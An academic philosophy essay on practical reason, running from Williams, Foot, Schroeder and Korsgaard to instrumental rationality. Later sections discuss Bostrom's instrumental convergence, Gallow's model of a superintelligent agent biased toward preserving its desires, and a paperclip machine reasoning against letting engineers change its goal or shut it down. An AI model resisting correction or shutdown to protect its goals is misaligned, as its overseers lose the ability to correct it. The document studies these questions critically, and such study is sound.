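If no such process would change the nephew's mind, Williams has to say that the nephew has a reason to kill his uncle, though perhaps also stronger reasons not to. Williams similarly accepts that a man who needs medicine has no reason to take it if he has no false beliefs and could not come to care about his health by deliberating. He adds that we rarely know all of this about anyone. When we insist that such a man has a reason, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

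Not everyone who talks about reasons accepts this condition. In Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. His relatives might say there is a reason for him to join, and maintain this even after learning that nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams calls this a claim about an external reason, and thinks all such claims are probably false.

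His argument starts from the idea that if something is a reason for a person to act, he must be able to act for that reason. Owen cares nothing for family honour, so it could move him only if he came to believe that it gave him a reason to join. If he believed this, he would already have a motive for joining, and so an ordinary internal reason. The relatives must therefore mean that Owen, as he is now, would acquire the motive if he deliberated correctly. But he has no motive from which such deliberation could start, and if he did, the reason would have been internal all along.

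Those who believe in external reasons can object at the last step that Owen could deliberate correctly by recognizing that family honour matters, whether or not his present motives lead there. Williams would ask what makes this correct deliberation and not just a change of heart. That is a fair question about family honour, but it is less troubling when the reason is that a stranger is in agony, because many people think that anyone who fails to see this as a reason is missing something. Philosophers also disagree about how Williams's argument is supposed to work. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* distinguishes four versions of the standard reading, finds weaknesses in them all, and proposes another.

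### Foot on morality and etiquette

Owen's relatives could still say that he ought to join, without claiming that he has a reason to. Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), argues that the moral "ought" often applies to people without giving them a reason to act.

People stop giving Max advice about evading arrest once they learn that he doesn't intend to evade it, but they don't withdraw a moral "should" when the listener turns out not to care. Foot notes that a "should" based on club rules persists in the same way. A secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not take it back when he learns that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there. The member may still have no reason to obey, so the persistence of the moral "should" cannot show that everyone has a reason to be moral.

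Defenders of the categorical imperative therefore need some further difference between morality and club rules. One suggestion is that it is irrational to ignore morality. Foot replies that people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, which an immoral man need not do. He "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". This is the account of irrationality a Humean would give, and a Kantian will not accept it. Another suggestion is that we simply have to do what is right, whatever we want. We say that we have to do something when someone forces us, when we would suffer for refusing, or when we have taken on a role, as a nurse has to make her rounds. People who say that we have to be moral don't mean any of these. Foot suspects that they are reporting a feeling left by strict moral teaching, just as a person can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is.

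Foot did not think that this made morality fragile or selfish. A man may want other people's good for its own sake, and then he has a reason to help them even without a reward. She compared moral people to volunteers, and noted that during the siege of Leningrad the citizens were not troubled that they had only one another's devotion to the city to rely on. She also thought that a person's interests, as well as his desires, give him reasons, so her view is not purely desire-based.

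The Kant scholar Lewis White Beck replied to an earlier version of the paper in *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1971), arguing that morality is more like logic than like etiquette. A traveller can escape local etiquette by going abroad, but can't escape logic. Logic also defines its own goal, since being consistent is just reasoning by certain rules. Beck thinks that being worthy of happiness is likewise just acting on principles of a certain kind.

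The comparison with logic doesn't quite answer Foot. The rules of chess also define checkmate, but someone who dislikes chess has no reason to pursue checkmate. Logic seems special because we can hardly think without it, so Beck would have to show that we can hardly act without morality. He does identify a drawback of Foot's view. If it is right, we cannot reject a system of hypothetical imperatives on the ground that the ends it serves are unworthy.

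Foot later gave up the view. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she denied that reasons must depend on the agent's desires, and held that someone who disregards what justice requires is failing in practical rationality. She had also changed her mind earlier, having thought before 1972 that it was necessary to show that virtue benefits the virtuous person.

### Ronnie, Bradley and the party

Mark Schroeder tries to keep the Humean view while allowing that even someone like Foot's amoral man has moral reasons. Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), uses the example of a party at which there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley does not, so Ronnie has a reason to go that Bradley lacks. The reason is that there will be dancing. Ronnie's desire explains why this fact is a reason for him, but it is not itself the reason. His definition is roughly this:

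A fact R is a reason for a person to do A if and only if she desires some outcome p and R helps explain why her doing A would promote p.

For Ronnie, R is the fact that there will be dancing, A is going to the party, and p is that he dances. The definition uses no evaluative terms, so the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Slaves of the Passions* calls the analysis reductive and non-normative. Separating the reason from the desire also helps answer the common complaint that Humeans portray people as self-absorbed. A woman who helps her friend may think only of the friend's trouble, and that trouble is her reason, even though it would not be one if she did not care about her friend.

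Under this definition, it takes very little for someone to have a reason to do something. If you want to get enough iron, the fact that your car contains iron is a reason for you to eat your car. Schroeder accepts this. He thinks it sounds false because people normally mention a reason only when it is worth considering, and this one is far weaker than the reasons against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same defence of the claim that a hungry person has a reason to kill himself because that would end his hunger, and cites Gertken and Kiesewetter as rejecting the defence.

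This explanation works only for weak reasons, and the nephew's hatred of his uncle is strong. Schroeder can reply that the weight of a reason depends on further reasons about how much weight to give it when deliberating, not on the strength of the desire behind it. He can then say that the nephew has a reason to poison his uncle, but a very weak one. But those further reasons must also come from desires, and the nephew's desires may not supply them.

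The theory also seems to give some people too few reasons. Suppose a man sees a stranger in need and wants nothing that helping her would obviously serve. Some Humeans accept that he may have no reason to help, and Sharon Street defends this kind of conclusion about people whose values are strange but consistent. Schroeder replies that some actions may promote almost any desire a person could have. If helping people in need is one of them, the man has a reason to help no matter what he wants.

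Acting on a reason of this kind might promote the man's desires only slightly, which is another reason why Schroeder does not want the reason's weight to depend on how strong those desires are. His replies about the car and the stranger both assume that it takes very little to promote an end, so whether they succeed depends on what counts as promoting one.

### What it takes to promote an end

On the natural definition, an action promotes an end if it makes the end more likely than some baseline. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that three obvious choices of baseline fail.

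Schroeder holds that an action promotes an end only if it makes the end more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job and will get it if he does nothing more, but will lose it if he does anything else. Artie can plainly promote his end by doing nothing. But doing nothing cannot make the job more likely than doing nothing does, so by Schroeder's test it does not promote his end.

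Finlay has suggested comparing how likely the end is if the agent does the action with how likely it is if he doesn't. Suppose instead that Artie will certainly get the job if he writes to the head of department or to the dean, and will lose it if he writes to the president. If he didn't write to the head of department, he would write to the dean. He will then certainly get the job whether or not he writes to the head of department, so on this test writing to her doesn't promote his end, even though it guarantees that he gets the job.

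The remaining answer compares the probability of the end just before the action with its probability just afterwards. Artie has the job and now wants tenure. He is conscientious, so he will probably publish regularly:

| Artie's plan | Probability that he adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish now and then | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

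Before he chooses, his probability of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.91. If he decides to publish occasionally, that probability falls to 0.75. The test therefore implies that publishing occasionally works against his getting tenure, which is absurd, since it gives him a good chance.

The problem arises partly because the starting probability counts Artie's own habits, as it did with the traveller who usually drove to the airport by the worse route. But treating his options as equally likely, as Finlay does in his account of "ought", would not solve it, because the result would still depend on which options he had. With all three plans available, the starting probability would be about 0.57, and publishing now and then would promote tenure. If never publishing were not an option, the starting probability would be 0.85, and publishing now and then would again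 count against tenure.

Sharadin's solution, developed with Finnur Dellsén, is to stop looking for a single baseline. On this view, an action promotes an end only in comparison with some other action. Publishing now and then promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Writing to the head of department promotes getting the job compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean.

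If reasons depend on promotion, they are comparative too. Ronnie has a reason to go to the party rather than stay at home, but perhaps none to go to the party rather than a dance hall. This makes the car example less of a problem for the Humean view. You may have a reason to eat the car rather than get no iron at all, but not rather than take an iron tablet.

Other philosophers explain promotion without probability. On the fit-based account, an action promotes an end if it makes the world more like the world the agent is aiming at. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain she counts brings the world closer to that. Defenders of this account point out that a person can get closer even to an impossible end, which no action can make more likely. But many ordinary means, such as buying a lottery ticket, only improve the agent's chances, and the ticket doesn't make the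 buyer richer before the draw. Sharadin does not reject the account, and notes that its defenders usually combine it with probability in some way.

Sharadin's main concern is an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines much more intelligent than people. Bostrom argues that such a machine would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, almost whatever its final goal, and that this could be disastrous for us. Sharadin replies that it depends on the alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if the machine has to choose between those two. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. The fit-based account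 doesn't help Bostrom either, since having a million dollars does not by itself make the world any more like one in which the person has the gum.

Bostrom's own examples are goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most machines would have goals like this. He adds that trying to acquire extreme resources is harder and riskier than trying to acquire moderate ones, so it may not make a machine more likely to achieve even these goals. This point is weaker if the machine is powerful enough to acquire extreme resources easily.

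Schroeder's reply about the stranger in need faces a similar difficulty, because it also depends on a kind of action that promotes almost any end. Helping her probably promotes almost any end better than attacking her does. But the indifferent man wants to know why he should help her rather than walk past, and if all he wants is to buy gum before the shop closes, he is more likely to get the gum by walking past.

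## The coherence view: what having an end requires, now and later

The man who walks past the stranger intends to buy gum before the shop closes. Suppose he believes he will get it only if he goes in now, but he does not intend to go in. His attitudes conflict, and on the coherence view this is a fault in him whether or not he has any reason to buy gum. He is breaking the instrumental rule. Philosophers disagree about exactly what that rule requires, and more recently about whether someone can break it by giving up an end.

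A person can fail to intend a necessary means to her end without being incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing pain. She doesn't have to intend the pain, because she will cause it anyway, but she does have to intend to use her instruments, since otherwise the tooth will stay in. A student beginning a doctorate knows that she will eventually have to submit some final paperwork, but she doesn't yet have to intend to submit it if she trusts that she will form the intention in time. So failing to intend a means is incoherent only when a person believes that she won't achieve her end unless she intends the means now. Raz points out that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may therefore be very rare.

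With these refinements, a person is incoherent at a given time if, at that time, she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

### Narrow and wide scope

Let I(E) stand for intending the end, I(M) for intending the means, and B for believing that you will achieve the end only if you intend the means. O means "you ought to make it the case that", and the arrow means "if … then". Philosophers have stated the rule in two ways.

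*Narrow scope:* (I(E) and B) → O(I(M))

If you intend the end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend the means, then you ought to intend the means.

*Wide scope:* O((I(E) and B) → I(M))

You ought to make it the case that, if you intend the end and have that belief, you intend the means.

The scope of the "ought" is the part of the sentence it governs. In the narrow rule it governs only the intention to take the means, and in the wide rule it governs the whole conditional. The arrow is the plain conditional of logic, which is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so we can also write the wide rule as O(not I(E), or not B, or I(M)).

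The same people break both rules, namely those who intend the end, have the belief and do not intend the means. But the rules have different implications for what these people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* uses the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Suppose he does not intend to kill him. Under the narrow rule, he ought to intend it, because he meets both of the rule's conditions. This is hard to accept. Before he decided to stay in power, it was presumably not true that he ought to intend a murder, and the decision alone does not seem enough to make it true. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem, because the ruler seems to create an "ought" out of nothing, like someone lifting himself by his own bootstraps.

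The wide rule avoids the problem. Suppose a woman planning an evening out ought not to both drink and drive. She can comply by staying sober or by taking the bus, so even if she is going to drink, this rule alone does not imply that she ought to take the bus. Similarly, the ruler ought to do at least one of three things: stop intending to stay in power, stop believing that staying in power requires him to intend the killing, or intend the killing. He can satisfy the rule by deciding to resign.

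One could also avoid bootstrapping by saying that people have reason to take the means only to ends they should have. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* objects that this cannot explain what is rational about good means-end reasoning toward a bad end. A poisoner who makes no plan to get the poison he knows he needs is muddled in a way that an efficient poisoner is not, even if neither has any reason to buy the poison.

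We can also make bootstrapping less alarming by weakening the "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that the rule is only a standard of proper functioning, which gives nobody a reason to comply. A jammed guillotine needs oil to work properly, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to oil it. The narrow rule is much less objectionable if it means only that the ruler isn't working properly as a planner until he intends the killing. Kantians have tried to determine whether the rule has more authority than this.

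### Three ways out

A person who breaks the wide rule can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. Mark Schroeder, Niko Kolodny and others object that the rule treats these responses alike, although they do not seem equally rational.

Suppose a woman intends to run a marathon in the spring and believes that she will finish only if she intends to start training now, but she doesn't intend to. She could become coherent by deciding to train or by giving up the marathon. She could also do it by talking herself into believing that she will finish without training, although she has learned nothing new. That seems a worse way to become coherent.

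A different objection is that dropping an end, such as running the marathon, may seem more like escaping from the requirement than coming to comply with it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Similarly, someone who leaves a chess club no longer breaks its rules, but we wouldn't say he has started to obey them.

John Brunero, among others, has defended the wide rule against objections of this kind. A natural defence is that a rule can forbid a combination of attitudes without ranking the ways of avoiding it. The runner's change of belief is wrong because it goes against her evidence, and a separate requirement on belief already forbids that. If she read a good study showing that people like her can finish a marathon without training, changing her belief would be the best of the three responses. So the wide rule is right not to exclude it in general.

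The same defence works for many cases of dropping an end. The ruler would do better to give up power than to intend the killing. A physician who gives up on curing a patient because the treatment is tedious does worse than one who carries it out. The ruler and the physician differ in how much reason they have to pursue their ends, which the wide rule is not meant to measure.

A harder case is someone who drops every plan as soon as she has to do anything to carry it out. She gives up the marathon when she has to train, then the piano when she has to practise. If she drops each end promptly, she never breaks the wide rule. Something is wrong with the way she has ends, but the wide rule does not identify it. Defenders can say that she violates some other requirement, perhaps one of stability over time, and that nobody should expect a rule about attitudes held at a single time to cover this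 problem too.

*Shifting Scope* proposes a compromise in which instrumental rationality has two aspects. A narrow-scope requirement applies to agents who have reason to do what they intend to do. A wide-scope requirement also covers agents who have no such reason. On this model, the physician ought to intend the treatment, while the ruler only has to avoid the incoherent combination. These verdicts are attractive, but they depend on first settling which agents have reason to pursue their ends. A Humean who thinks the ruler's desire for power gives him such a reason might have to apply the narrow requirement to him too, and the bootstrapping problem would return.

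### Ends that cannot be given up

At the start of the evening, the woman who ought not both to drink and to drive can comply by not drinking or by not driving. After three glasses of wine she can comply only by not driving, and then it is natural to say that she ought not to drive. The ruler could be in a similar position if he can neither stop intending to stay in power nor change his belief about what this requires. He can then satisfy the wide rule only by intending the killing. If we accept that a person who ought to do something also ought to take any necessary means to it, it follows that he ought to intend the killing, which is the conclusion the wide rule was supposed to avoid. Kieran Setiya raised this problem, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan.

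We could reject the principle that "ought" passes from ends to necessary means. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book. He can review it only if he accepts the commission, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. If he ought not to accept, the principle is false. Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that the professor would then be unable to do everything he ought to do, because he ought both to accept and write the review and to decline. Even if Kiesewetter is wrong, the example gives little reason to reject the principle in the ruler's case, because accepting the commission is unlikely to lead to a review, whereas the ruler becomes coherent as soon as he intends the killing.

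A more promising reply is to deny that the ruler ought to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a college that can improve its policy only by killing an old don, because any change needs a unanimous vote and he opposes every one. It is more plausible to deny that anyone ought to improve the policy than to conclude that someone ought to kill him. Similarly, if the ruler can become coherent only by intending a murder, perhaps he ought to stay incoherent. This seems right, but it means giving up the claim that everyone always ought to be coherent.

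Michael Bratman explains why the ruler might lack even a reason to be coherent. On his view, we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves. Someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent there, and coherence can't give the ruler a reason to intend the killing. Bratman accepts that the ruler would still violate a requirement of rationality by being incoherent, though he would have no reason to satisfy it.

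Brunero defends the wide rule elsewhere, but he has a counterexample to this way of protecting it. In it, the ruler doesn't know that his ambition is fixed. He reflects carefully on whether to stay in power, decides to stay, and forms the intention to kill his rival. He appears to be governing himself, even though he could not have given up the end. On Bratman's account, he would then have a reason to be coherent, which would give him a reason to intend the killing.

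Raz's view of reasons raises a problem for the wide rule even when the ruler is free to resign. Raz holds that if someone has a reason to bring about one thing or another, he has a reason to bring about each of them. If the ruler has a reason to drop the end, change the belief or intend the means, he would therefore have a reason to intend the means, here the killing. Some philosophers reject Raz's principle because it also gives a hungry person a reason to kill himself. Others reply that the hungry person does have such a reason, but one too weak to mention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, they could say the same about the ruler's reason to intend the killing, so his case gives them no special objection to the wide rule.

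Way (2010), in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*, argues that three serious objections to wide-scope accounts depend on one assumption about the reasons behind the instrumental requirement, and defends a wide-scope version that doesn't make that assumption. If a defence like this succeeds, people may satisfy the requirement by dropping their ends, at least when they can.

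### Dropping an end on purpose

Bostrom's claim that almost any intelligent machine would have a reason to acquire resources is part of his broader thesis of instrumental convergence. The thesis is that certain things help an agent achieve almost any final end, so a very intelligent agent will probably pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. One of these is keeping its present goals. A machine that wants paperclips will probably bring about fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so Bostrom expects it to resist having its goal changed.

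Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals as a means to achieving them. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. An ends-rational agent might keep a goal because it is worth having. But the convergence thesis is supposed to apply whatever the agent's goals are, so it concerns means-rationality alone. Its defenders therefore have to show that an agent that abandons a goal thereby fails to take a required means to some goal it has.

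Southan, Ward and Semler argue that means-rationality does not forbid an agent from abandoning a goal. Until the agent abandons the goal, it may be doing everything the goal requires. Afterwards it does nothing to achieve the goal, but it no longer has that goal. So it never fails to take a means required by a goal it has at the time. They do not predict that agents will abandon their goals, and their argument allows that keeping a goal can be useful for achieving it.

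A critic has replied with a simplified version of one of their own cases. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she can press a button that will preserve this goal overnight. She knows that if she doesn't, she will wake up without the goal and never finish the wall. She spends the first day painting but doesn't press the button. On the second day she has lost interest and leaves the wall half painted.

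According to the critic, Marian goes wrong on the first day. While she is deciding whether to press the button, she still has the goal of painting the wall, so by not pressing it she fails to take a necessary means to a goal she has at the time.

The authors discuss an objection of this kind and make an exception for it. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its end. For example, a man who intends to drive to work tomorrow can't rationally sell his only car tonight. But they think it is different when the means is having the goal itself. The man without a car will fail to get to work while he still intends to get there, whereas Marian won't fail to paint the wall until she no longer has that goal.

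The two cases do differ in this way, but Marian still breaks the instrumental rule. A person can break that rule without failing at anything. Suppose someone intends to be at a wedding tomorrow morning, believes he will be there only if he sets an alarm, and goes to bed with no intention of setting one. He is incoherent tonight, even if a noisy neighbour wakes him in time. Marian is incoherent in the same way on the first day. She intends to paint the wall, believes she will do it only if she now intends to press the button, and does not intend to press it. These attitudes conflict regardless of what she will want on the second day.

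Marian could avoid the incoherence by giving up the wall on the first day. If she decides that the wall is fine as it is and stops intending to paint it, she can leave the button alone without failing to take the means to any end she still has. The wide rule allows this. So Southan, Ward and Semler are right that an agent can drop an end without breaking the instrumental rule. But the critic is right that an agent breaks the rule if it still has an end and allows itself to lose that end later.

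Deciding to drop an end usually leaves no such gap. Someone who decides not to finish painting a wall thereby stops intending to finish it. Desires are different, because we can't normally get rid of one just by deciding to. If Marian wants a blue wall more than anything else, she will still want it while she decides about the button, and if she doesn't press the button, she will be acting against her strongest desire. The critic's reply therefore applies more widely on the view that instrumental rationality consists in satisfying one's desires as far as possible than on a view about intentions.

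One could also question the step from "irrational at no time" to "not irrational". Sergio Tenenbaum holds that a person may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it (discussed in Andreou 2023). For example, a man who intends to write a book might take each day off because one more day can't make any difference. After ten years he has written nothing, yet it is hard to name the day on which he failed to take a necessary means. If Tenenbaum is right, Southan, Ward and Semler need to say more to show that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational. They can still point out that the man kept his end for all ten years, whereas Marian gave hers up within two days.

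### Which aim should Marian use?

We can make the disagreement more precise by scoring Marian's options. Suppose that if she presses the button, she has only a 0.9 chance of finishing the wall, because it might rain. If she doesn't press it, she will wake up with only one aim, to finish a short novel, and she has a 0.99 chance of doing that. An outcome scores 1 if she achieves the relevant aim and 0 otherwise.

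| What she does on the first day | Her aim on the second day | Expected score by her present aim | Expected score by the aim she will then have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | To finish the wall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leaves it alone | To finish the novel | 0 | 0.99 |

If Marian scores the future by her present aim, she should press the button, since 0.9 is more than 0. If she scores it by whatever aim she will then have, she should not press it, since 0.99 is more than 0.9. By the second method, she should also exchange any difficult aim for an easier one, and ideally for one she could not fail to achieve, such as that two and two should make four.

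The timing argument does not depend on this second way of scoring, since its conclusion is only that Marian may let the aim go, not that she should. It fits better with counting how often she fails at an aim that she has at the time of failing. Suppose there is no chance of rain. If she presses the button, she will finish the wall, so she fails at nothing. She also fails at nothing if she doesn't press it and wakes up with no aims. The two options tie, so by this count she may choose either. But with a 0.1 chance of rain, pressing gives her 0.1 expected failures, while waking up without aims still gives her none. The count would then favour abandoning any aim that carried a risk of failure. So a defender of the argument should not say that means-rationality consists in keeping the number of failures low.

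Standard decision theory uses the agent's present preferences, including her preferences about times when she will want something else. If Marian now prefers a blue wall tomorrow to a half-blue one, whatever she will want tomorrow, she should press the button. Some preferences about the future, though, depend on the desire lasting. Someone who wants lunch at noon usually wants it only if she will still be hungry, so a pill that took away her appetite would not frustrate her desire. But a mother who wants her children to be safe wants this even if she will one day stop caring, and she has a strong reason to refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to them.

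So whether pressing the button serves Marian's end depends on which kind of end it is. If she wants a blue wall only for as long as she cares about walls, pressing the button does not serve that end. Instrumental rationality does not determine which kind of end an agent should have.

### Gallow's bias towards keeping desires

Even if rationality does not require agents to preserve their desires, most rational agents might still do so. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks whether we should expect a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, to preserve her desires when we know nothing about what they are. He represents her desires by a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her better. He assumes that she always maximizes expected utility.

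Gallow grants Bostrom, for the sake of argument, that we should treat Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He makes this precise with three assumptions. Before we know anything about Sia, we expect every world to satisfy her equally well. Our probabilities are symmetric around that expectation, so she is as likely to like a world more than expected by a given amount as to like it less by that amount. Finally, we treat how well one world satisfies her as independent of how well any other does.

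In a one-off choice between two acts, these assumptions make Sia equally likely to prefer either. A critic of the paper objected that one-off choices are irrelevant to instrumental convergence, because the thesis is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later. Gallow replied that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of decisions. The bias towards keeping desires appears only in these sequences.

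In his simplest example, Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If she changes her desires, she will choose a. There are then three outcomes to compare:

- she keeps her desires and gets a;
- she keeps her desires and gets b;
- she changes her desires and gets a.

If Sia keeps her desires, she can have whichever of the two prizes she now likes better. Changing them is best for her only if she would rather change them and get *a* than keep them and get either prize. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 percent likely to keep them. If we also assume that the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, so the probability that she keeps her desires is 2/3. That probability would be 9/10 with nine prizes and 1/2, meaning no bias, with only one.

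The bias therefore comes from the choices that Sia keeps open by keeping her desires, and Gallow finds that the same mechanism favours acts that allow more choices later. This is not a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are drawn at random, other things are equal, and she settles on a plan at the outset and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more of her possible plans begin with playing. Gallow also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving one's own intelligence.

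In some decisions, keeping a goal is a bad way to achieve it. Gallow imagines that Sia repeatedly has to push one of two buttons, and that her only goal is to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing the left button changes her goal to pushing the right one as often as possible, and pushing the right button restores her original goal. In ten pushes, she could keep her present goal throughout only by pushing the right button every time, so she would never push the left one. If she starts with the left button and then alternates, she pushes it five times. Gallow claims only that in many decisions Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. He does not claim that she will usually keep them, because he has no way of saying how likely she is to face each kind of decision.

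Gallow's result also does not refute the timing argument. When Sia compares keeping her desires with changing them, Gallow scores both options by the desires she has now. This is the ordinary way to calculate expected utility, and it also implies that Marian should press her button. Southan, Ward and Semler could therefore accept the result and still deny that an agent who simply drops a goal has violated means-rationality.

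### Will artificial agents protect their goals?

The instrumental rule does not guarantee that artificial agents will protect their goals, because an agent can drop a goal outright without breaking the rule, however intelligent it is. We have more reason to expect an agent to protect its goals if it chooses by scoring possible futures according to its present goals, and if those goals are not conditional on its continuing to have them. Many people who worry about artificial intelligence have this kind of agent in mind, such as the paperclip maximizer. The timing argument gives little reassurance about this machine. When it chooses whether to let engineers change its goal, it still has that goal, and it can foresee that letting them would lead to fewer paperclips.

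Even a machine like this may have other goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent's survival may help it achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its final goals taken together. The same is true of keeping a goal. If the paperclip machine also wanted to please its owner, who was tired of paperclips, it might satisfy its present goals better overall by letting the owner remove its paperclip goal.

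How far an agent would go to keep its goals is a further question. Gallow thinks that an agent biased towards preserving its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change those desires. But he adds that people might also help it get what it wants, and that an agent can be more likely to exterminate humanity without being likely to do so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that humans value keeping their options open too, and that it does not follow that they would cause a catastrophe to do so.

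Whether real systems will score the future by their present goals depends on how people build and train them, and arguments about rationality can't settle that. Gallow suspects that a system trained for a task is more likely to have that task as a goal than something picked at random, though he sets this aside in his calculations. Engineers might hope to avoid the problem by building a machine that scores each future by the goals it would then have. A paperclip machine of this kind would have no reason to protect its goal just because the goal was its own. But if it could change its goals, it would have a reason to replace making paperclips with something it was certain to achieve, just as Marian's later aim gave her a reason to prefer the novel to the wall.

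## The Kantian view: having an end means holding oneself to it

Suppose the nephew intends to kill his uncle but does not intend to use the larger dose of poison that he believes necessary. He is breaking the instrumental rule, but he might ask why he should care. Most philosophers have said little in reply because they think it obvious that we must take the means to our ends. They argue instead about whether reason requires anything more. Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental rule needs a justification too, and that the only adequate justification shows that the rule cannot be the only requirement of practical reason.

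This matters for the Humean view because the rule applies to people whatever they want, so it seems to be a requirement that does not come from any desire. Kantians argue that anyone who accepts one such requirement has no principled basis for ruling out others, including moral ones.

### Korsgaard's argument

The argument begins with the idea that a rule can guide people only if they can break it. Donald Hubin illustrates this in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) with a king who isn't really telling anyone what to do, because nobody can disobey his commands.

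If a person's end were whatever her actions show she most wants, she could never break the rule that she should take the means to her ends, so the rule couldn't guide her. Howard, for example, refuses the injections he needs. We would like to say that he is neglecting the means to a long life. But on this definition, his refusal shows that his end was to avoid the needles, and refusing is an effective means to that. If he had accepted the injections, his end would have been a long life, and he would again have taken the means to it.

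Sinhababu avoids this result by appealing to Howard's stronger standing desire for a long life. But Korsgaard could still ask why Howard should act on that desire when another one moves him more.

She answers that having an end involves more than wanting something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that willing an end "just is committing yourself to realizing the end". The nephew has therefore committed himself to taking the means to his uncle's death, and he fails to keep that commitment when he does not intend to use the larger dose. Only the commitment is part of having an end. If keeping the commitment were also part of it, nobody could have an end while neglecting the means, and once again nobody could break the rule.

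Korsgaard thinks this improves on an older rationalist answer, which she finds in Kant's *Groundwork*. The older answer is that we should take the means to our ends because a perfectly rational agent would. The nephew could agree that a perfectly rational agent would do this and still be unmoved, but he can't so easily dismiss a commitment he has made himself.

Finally, she argues that to commit oneself to an end, one must take it to be good in some sense and think there is a reason to pursue it. Otherwise, it is hard to see how a commitment would differ from a strong desire.

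### Why the instrumental rule cannot stand alone

Korsgaard concludes that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless some ends are required. Her reasoning, roughly reconstructed, is that the instrumental rule gets its authority from the agent's commitment to her end, which involves regarding the end as worth pursuing. If no principles determined which ends were worth pursuing, she could choose between them only by how strongly she wanted each. Her end would again be whatever she most wanted, and she could not break the rule. So on this argument, a Humean cannot consistently accept the instrumental rule and reject all requirements on ends.

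Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, adds that the instrumental rule is not itself hypothetical. "You ought to exercise" may apply only to people who will to be healthy, but the requirement to take the means to the ends one wills applies to all rational beings. She argues that this requirement and the categorical imperative both follow from the fact that willing is a way of causing things. To will an end is to set oneself to cause it, and an agent's means are the causes available to the agent, so an agent who wills an end must take the means. Causes also operate according to laws, and a free will cannot take its law from outside itself, so Korsgaard thinks it must act on principles that are laws because of their universal form.

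The argument about means is more convincing than the argument about laws. A burglar might consistently follow the law of doing whatever pays best. Korsgaard could object that this law depends on his desire for money, and so comes from outside his will. A Humean will reply that his desires are as much a part of him as his will.

Kant thought the categorical imperative needed a special justification because, unlike a hypothetical imperative, it could not rely on the agent's desire for an end. Korsgaard thinks this contrast is mistaken because hypothetical imperatives don't get their authority from desire either. For example, if you had a duty to stay healthy, you would have a reason to exercise even if you did not want to be healthy.

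Korsgaard holds that wanting to be healthy only prompts you to consider exercising for the sake of your health. You have a reason to exercise only once you decide to pursue health. One might object that if exercise is so unpleasant that you stop wanting to be healthy, you no longer have to exercise, which seems to show that your desire gave the imperative its force. On her account, you are free to stop because you have given up your decision to pursue health, whatever made you give it up.

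She also holds that willing an end gives a person a reason to take the means only if both are morally permissible, so the nephew has no reason to use the larger dose. If he doesn't intend to use it, he still fails to do what he has committed himself to do. But if the commitment gives him no reason, it is less clear what authority the rule has over him. Korsgaard has explained why he must think he ought to use the larger dose, but not why he really ought to do anything.

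### Finlay's reversal

In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay accepts that people must be able to break a genuine rule. He argues that nobody can break the instrumental rule, and concludes that reason issues no such command. A command of reason would also have to be so clearly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it, and Finlay thinks no version of the instrumental rule passes both tests.

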